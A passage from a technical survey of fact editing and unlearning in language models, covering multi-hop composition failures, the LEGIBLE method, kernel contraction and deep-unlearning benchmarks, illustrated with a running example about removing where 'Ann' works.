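*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives a third diagnosis, that fine-tuning stores a fact in layers where it doesn't reach the layers used for reasoning. Dai, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 1,000 biomedical facts at a time, such as which gene a tissue expresses and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled about 99% of the facts but correctly answered only 8–18% of the questions that required combining two of them.

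The researchers then copied the hidden state for the first entity from one layer into another while the model processed the same question. When they used the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy rose to 32–54%. The states that helped came from early or late layers and were inserted into middle ones.

This procedure adds no information, so the gain suggests that the fine-tuned models already had much of what they needed. But the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.4% to 50.4%, compared with 19.4% when the inserted state came from an unrelated question. The procedure could copy a state from any of 28 layers to any other, which gave it hundreds of chances to hit the right answer, compared with 28 for the unrelated state, which always went into the layer it came from.

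Dai and colleagues also used their diagnosis to design a training loss, which pulls the first entity's state halfway through the network towards its state three quarters of the way through. Accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in the better of two Qwen models and from 13.2% to 15.7% in the larger of two Llama models. In Shi's tests, models trained with the same loss scored 11–25% on bridge questions, worse than with plain fine-tuning, and preserved only 3–16% of similar facts. In the Ann example, the loss makes the earlier state for "Ann" resemble the later one, but it does not make the state for "Ann's employer" resemble the state for "Bolt".

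Both studies point to the middle layers, but they may be describing different failures. In Shi's questions the first fact is new and the model learned the second during pretraining, while in the biomedical chains both facts are new.

### Why LEGIBLE needs no two-hop examples

LEGIBLE's success does not necessarily contradict *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, in which models never learned to combine facts about people who had been missing from two-hop statements. Those people and their friends and enemies were invented, so the models had never seen either fact in a chain used as a step in a longer one. By contrast, a model has read about Portugal in many contexts, and pretraining has probably given it practice in using "the capital of Portugal" as a second step. In the notation introduced earlier, the second fact is already in *B*₂, and LEGIBLE only has to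 put the new one into *B*₁.

Small networks can also use an isolated fact as the first hop, provided the second-hop fact has appeared in two-hop training. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why ordinary fine-tuning does so badly at this. They took the bridge state produced by an isolated fact and inserted it into a two-hop training question with the same bridge entity. Early in training, the network usually failed to answer after this swap. The success rate rose much later, together with accuracy on new questions that began with isolated facts. Long training on both kinds of fact had gradually given the same entity the same representation everywhere. A short round of fine-tuning probably does too little to align the representations, whereas LEGIBLE encourages this alignment directly.

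Pretrained models have another advantage over networks trained from scratch. A network trained from scratch need not connect "Bolt" as an output with "Bolt" as an input. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, supplied this link by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Small networks trained only on these examples and single facts could then answer two-hop questions. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the simplest data and fell as the number of relations grew. They suggest that pretraining gives large models a latent version of this link because the models learn to copy and restate text.

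However, the simplified network they analysed answered by directly associating the first item with the last, a shortcut it formed even though no training example contained the two-hop answer. When Venuto and Venuto tried the same examples on more complex data, again without two-hop training, their network didn't learn to compose at all.

A right answer after a LEGIBLE edit could in principle also come from such a shortcut, a direct link from Ann to Turin. One of Shi's tests makes this unlikely for most of the right answers. Putting the old entity back into the bridge of LEGIBLE-edited models lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%, but answers that came from a direct link should not have changed.

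LEGIBLE may not fully separate Ann's employer from the employer's city. By layer 24, the state for "Bolt" may already contain "Turin", in which case LEGIBLE would write part of the conclusion into the model's entry for Ann. If Bolt later moved to Geneva and its location were edited, the model might still place Ann in Turin. Using layer 10 for the target still gave 57–59% in Qwen2.5, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on such a late state. Editing Bolt's location after editing Ann's employer would directly test whether the two facts stay separate.

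### From one edit to many

All the results for LEGIBLE come from one preprint, whose largest model, a version of Qwen2.5, has 14 billion weights. That model answered 78% of the bridge questions after LEGIBLE, 38% after fine-tuning and 61% with its original facts. The gain didn't shrink with model size over the small range tested.

A bigger uncertainty is how many facts the method can change at once. In the MQuAKE tests, each edit had its own set of added weights and started from the original model. One exception is Balesni and colleagues' test, in which 20 facts were written together. In another experiment, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite 213 facts that Qwen2.5 could already recall, without changing their content. Rewriting them one at a time raised accuracy from 75% to 89% on two-hop questions whose relations had not appeared in the training. Writing all 213 into the same weights raised it only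 to 81%, less than half the gain.

LEGIBLE also did less well on the test with fictional people and companies that Liu, Durrett and Choi built for PropMEND. It raised Qwen2.5's score from 8% to 34% on one part and from 4% to 21% on the other.

The method also depends on what the model has already learned about the new entity. If Bolt is a company founded last month, the original model's state when it processes the name contains nothing about Turin. The engineer then has to teach the model where Bolt is, in a form that works as a second hop. Zhang and colleagues did this by training the upper layers further, and Venuto and Venuto did it with shifted copies of single facts, but both worked with eight-layer networks and invented symbols instead of sentences.

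## How can a fact be removed when it follows from other stored facts?

The better a model combines facts, the harder it is to remove one. Suppose Ann asks a company to remove the city where she works from its model. The engineers delete the stored fact "Ann works in Lyon", but the model still stores the facts that she works at Acme and that Acme is in Lyon. Anyone can work out the city by asking the model two questions, so the engineers need to find out which other facts to delete.

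Hansson's *Kernel contraction* (1994) describes a way to do this for belief bases. The contraction of *B*₁ and *B*₂ at the start looked for the largest parts of a base that don't imply the unwanted sentence. Kernel contraction looks for the smallest parts that do. Booth, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction*, define a kernel of a set *B* for a sentence *p* as any set *X* for which

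*X* ⊆ *B*, *p* ∈ Cn(*X*), and *p* ∉ Cn(*Y*) for every *Y* ⊂ *X*

A kernel is a set of sentences in the base that implies *p* but stops implying it if any sentence is removed. An incision function picks at least one sentence from every kernel, and the contraction removes those sentences. Any part of the base that implies *p* contains a whole kernel, so the remaining sentences cannot imply *p*.

### Four ways to forget where Ann works

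Suppose an agent's base contains four statements about Ann and her surroundings:

- *a*: Ann works at Acme.
- *m*: Acme is in Lyon.
- *o*: Ann shares an office with Bo.
- *b*: Bo's office is in Lyon.

If we assume that people work where their employer and their office are, "Ann works in Lyon" has two kernels, {*a*, *m*} and {*o*, *b*}. To remove it, the agent has to give up one statement from each kernel, so there are four smallest removals.

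| Removed | What the agent loses besides Ann's city |
|---|---|
| *a* and *o* | Ann's employer and whom she shares an office with |
| *a* and *b* | Ann's employer and the location of Bo's office |
| *m* and *o* | Acme's location and whom Ann shares an office with |
| *m* and *b* | The locations of Acme and of Bo's office |

If the base also stores "Ann works in Lyon" directly, that sentence forms a third kernel by itself, so every removal has to include it.

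Kernels can overlap. If the agent knew the location of Bo's office only because Bo also works at Acme, then *m* would be in both kernels, and removing *m* alone would be enough. But the agent would then no longer know the city of anyone else at Acme, so removing the fewest statements can easily lose the most other facts.

Logic doesn't determine which of the four to choose. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as their usefulness in inquiry or deliberation. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. "Acme is in Lyon" helps answer questions about the whole staff, so on this view the agent should probably keep it and give up "Ann works at Acme".

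Storing more consequences creates more kernels. In an example from Booth and colleagues, the sentences "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*" form a single kernel for "if *p* then *r*". Once the set contains everything that follows from these two sentences, there are three kernels. A model trained on the consequences of its facts, as in deductive closure training, may likewise have more routes to a conclusion that someone later wants to remove.

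### Deep unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds certain information, without putting a new fact in its place. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, stated the problem of derivable facts in terms very close to Hansson's. Let *K* be the facts a model holds, *R* a set of inference rules, and Ω(*K*, *R*) everything one can derive from *K* by those rules. A method that removes the facts *U* deeply unlearns a target *k* if

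*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

A minimal deep unlearning set is a choice of *U* that achieves this and has no smaller part that does. The four removals in Ann's case are such sets. Wu and colleagues score a method against whichever minimal set *U*\* it comes closest to removing:

recall = |*U* ∩ *U*\*| / |*U*\*|

accuracy = share of the facts outside *U*\* that the model still holds

Suppose a model stores *a*, *m*, *o*, *b* and "Ann works in Lyon", and a method removes *a*, *m* and "Ann works in Lyon". Each of the closest minimal sets has three members, and the method has removed two of them, so recall is 2/3. The model has kept one of the two facts outside the set, so accuracy is 1/2. The method has removed three of the model's five facts, but Ann's city still follows from *o* and *b*, the two facts about Bo.

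To test real models, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deriving one relationship from others. For example, if Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father and Camila Flores's husband, then Wyatt is Camila's child. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on the facts, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods.

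No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. The best result came from gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target less probable. When it reached a recall of at least 0.8 on Llama 2, the model had kept 77% of the other facts on average, a large loss for forgetting a single relationship. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did so without much damage.

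The threshold of 0.8 is also lenient. If recall is below 1, the target still follows from the remaining facts, so a method could pass the threshold without meeting the definition. However, family relationships are unusually tightly connected. Removing one can require removing more than ten others, and for over half of the facts the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Most facts about someone's job can probably be derived in fewer ways.

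### When the support is uncertain

Real facts rarely come with a complete list of rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used facts from YAGO3-10, a large database drawn partly from Wikipedia, and weighted each by the model's confidence, which they measured by asking the model whether the fact was true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options. A fact counted if the model chose "yes" and the entropy of its three probabilities was at most 1 bit, the entropy of an even choice between two options. They collected the facts that connect the target's two entities in up to three steps, and another language model rated from 0 to 5 how confidently the target could be inferred from them.

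One study tested five unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 200 target facts for each model. In most settings, the measured effect of unlearning was at least 20% smaller when the evaluation included facts connected to the target than when it covered the target alone, and in more than half of the settings it was over 30% smaller.

In one case, a model had become unsure whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still believed that the firm is known for a company called Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These two facts make the target a good guess but don't imply it, since an architect may be known for a client without having designed all its buildings. Kernels in the strict sense would miss such support. Including it makes the result depend on what the judge rates as a good guess, although its ratings correlated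 strongly with those of human raters on 50 test cases.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of map into a method for choosing what to remove. Its system, DUMIC, searches for chains of facts that lead to the target. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, it then looks for the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence. If the model's confidence is 0.9 in *a*, 0.95 in *m*, 0.6 in *o* and 0.7 in *b*, the set to remove for Ann's city is *a* and *o*, with a total of 1.5. This is an incision function that selects facts by confidence. Confidence is only a rough stand-in for value, however, since a model may have low confidence in a fact that its users need.

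The test used facts about Harry Potter characters, with 100 target facts for each of two models. These results are for one unlearning method, which treats the unwanted facts as bad examples while training on facts to keep. The forgetting score measures how much the method weakened the chains that lead to the target, with a maximum of 1.

| What the method unlearned | Qwen3.5 27B, forgetting | Qwen3.5 27B, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B, forgetting | Gemma 4 31B, nearby answers unchanged |
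|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| The target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| The target and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

With Qwen, the cut gives most of the benefit of removing everything, with much smaller drawbacks. With Gemma, it leaves much of the support in place, possibly in part because the search misses chains. For Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the books. When the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, Qwen's average forgetting score fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

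Unlearning only the target fact also weakened the chains of facts that support it, even though the training data for that condition included none of the supporting facts. Edits often damage related facts in this way. A perfect forgetting score can also mean that the model is broken. With plain gradient ascent on all supporting facts, Gemma scored 1.00 on forgetting but 0 on both nearby facts and a test of general reasoning.

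Wei and colleagues found the same trade-off. On Llama, the method that best prevented inference made the target facts 90% less inferable, but left only 17.5% of the model's answers about nearby facts unchanged. Another method made the targets 58.5% less inferable and left 93.6% of nearby answers unchanged, so the trade-off isn't always that severe. But that method had almost no effect on Qwen2.5.

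### Consequences of the forgotten fact

Unlearning can also fail when the model no longer states a fact but still gives answers that depend on it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. If a belief base derived the continent only from the nationality, removing the nationality would remove the continent too. The model may have stored the continent separately, or unlearning may have changed only its response to the direct question about nationality.

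Qian and colleagues measured forgetting as the share of its original accuracy that a model lost, on direct questions and on six kinds of indirect ones. With one method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 59.0% of its accuracy on direct questions and slightly more, 63.5%, on ordinary chains of facts. It lost only 34.9% on questions that require eliminating alternatives and 27.6% on those that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Guessing may explain some of this difference, because a question about alternatives narrows down the possible answers.

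Unlearning can also be weak on reversed questions. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) reports tests on Llama 3 8B in which a common unlearning method raised the forgetting score from 0.07 to 0.64 on direct questions and from 0.11 to 0.41 on multi-hop questions, but only from 0.10 to 0.21 on reversed ones. We would expect the low reversed score if the model stores the two directions of a fact separately. The paper's own method, which also trains the model to keep its answers about closely related facts, scored 1.00 on direct and multi-hop questions and 0.73 on reversed ones. It trained only on direct questions, so forgetting can sometimes spread to consequences that the training did not target.

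### Facts that come back in writing

Under Wu and colleagues' definition, a fact is derivable if the rules lead to it in any number of steps, whoever applies them. A model that answers immediately draws far fewer conclusions. If it stores "Ann works in Lyon" and can't combine its other facts in one forward pass, the stored sentence is the only kernel that affects its immediate answers. Once the engineers delete this sentence, the model stops answering "Lyon" immediately, so a test of immediate answers finds nothing wrong. But when the model reasons in writing, it can use the kernels {*a*, *m*} and {*o*, *b*} to conclude again that Ann works in Lyon.

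*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that after unlearning, a reasoning model can seem from its final answers to have forgotten something that its written reasoning still contains. *CiPO* (2026) therefore scores final answers and reasoning separately, and checks whether the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten fact.

Such a leak doesn't prove that the model derived the fact. Writing also helps models recall what they have stored, so the unlearning may have failed to delete the stored copy. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* found that unlearning reduced performance on mathematics and science problems, so a model that no longer gives Ann's city may still hold every premise but reason too poorly to derive it.

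Newer methods do better on indirect questions. Before unlearning, the model in *REDaCT* (2026) leaked the unwanted content on every indirect question. Afterwards, its forgetting score was at least 0.977 out of 1 on two sets of facts and 0.921 on a third. But the method works by detecting leaks and steering the model towards a refusal, so the facts may still be in the weights. The indirect questions also asked about the forgotten facts in groups, rather than testing whether the model could derive one of them from facts it was supposed to keep.

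In the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) use the term "behavioural suppression" for blocking an answer without removing the underlying information. They argue that a refusal alone can't show that the information has been removed, and that testing the model can't show that it has been removed from a system that also draws on documents or a memory. In Ann's case, a staff list in such a memory could restore the premise that the engineers removed from the weights.

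*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test can also make successful unlearning look like failure by giving the model substantial new information. For example, if a tester writes that Ann works at Acme and the model answers "Lyon", we learn only that the model has retained Acme's location.

### Which premises are worth removing?

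The main objection to deep unlearning is that it destroys knowledge people want to keep. Acme's location is public and useful, and Ann's request is no reason to delete it. Deleting it would also achieve little, because anyone who learns from the model that Ann works at Acme can look up where Acme is.

A removal fails if Ann's city still follows from the model's remaining facts together with what the person asking already knows or can easily find out. If the locations of Acme and of Bo's office are both public, removing them from the model doesn't break either kernel, so of the four removals that logic allows, only removing *a* and *o* works. Both are facts about Ann.

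A broader approach is to delete every statement about the person. Any derivation of Ann's city has to use at least one statement about Ann, unless the model believes that everybody works in Lyon. Deleting them all would therefore break every kernel without deleting Acme's location, but it would also remove facts that she may not mind the model holding.

Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, try to remove a model's knowledge of an entity by editing MLP blocks so that the model answers "unknown" or something similar. They collect facts about the entity from Wikidata, phrase them in several ways and compute a change for each. When they computed these changes independently, the changes often pointed in conflicting directions, and some facts survived. Their method adds a penalty that keeps each altered hidden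 state close to the average of the others, and it made models forget more than earlier methods did on two benchmarks. The "consistency" in the title refers to the directions of the changes, and the penalty does not depend on what the remaining facts imply.

The list of facts can also be incomplete. A list of facts with Ann as the subject would miss "Bo shares an office with Ann", and the model may hold facts that Wikidata lacks. *Confess What You Know* (2026) builds the list by asking the model about the entity. In one example, a model trained on such a list expressed uncertainty about a personal detail of a fictitious author, while models trained on lists compiled in other ways still stated the detail. But a model's answers give only a sample of the facts it holds, as the attempts to list whole belief bases showed.

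Sometimes the engineers must keep one of the premises. A staff directory might have to give Ann's employer, Acme, but not her city. If everyone can find out where Acme is, no contraction can meet both requirements, because her city follows from her employer and Acme's location. The engineers can train the model to decline questions about her city, but people can still work out the answer.
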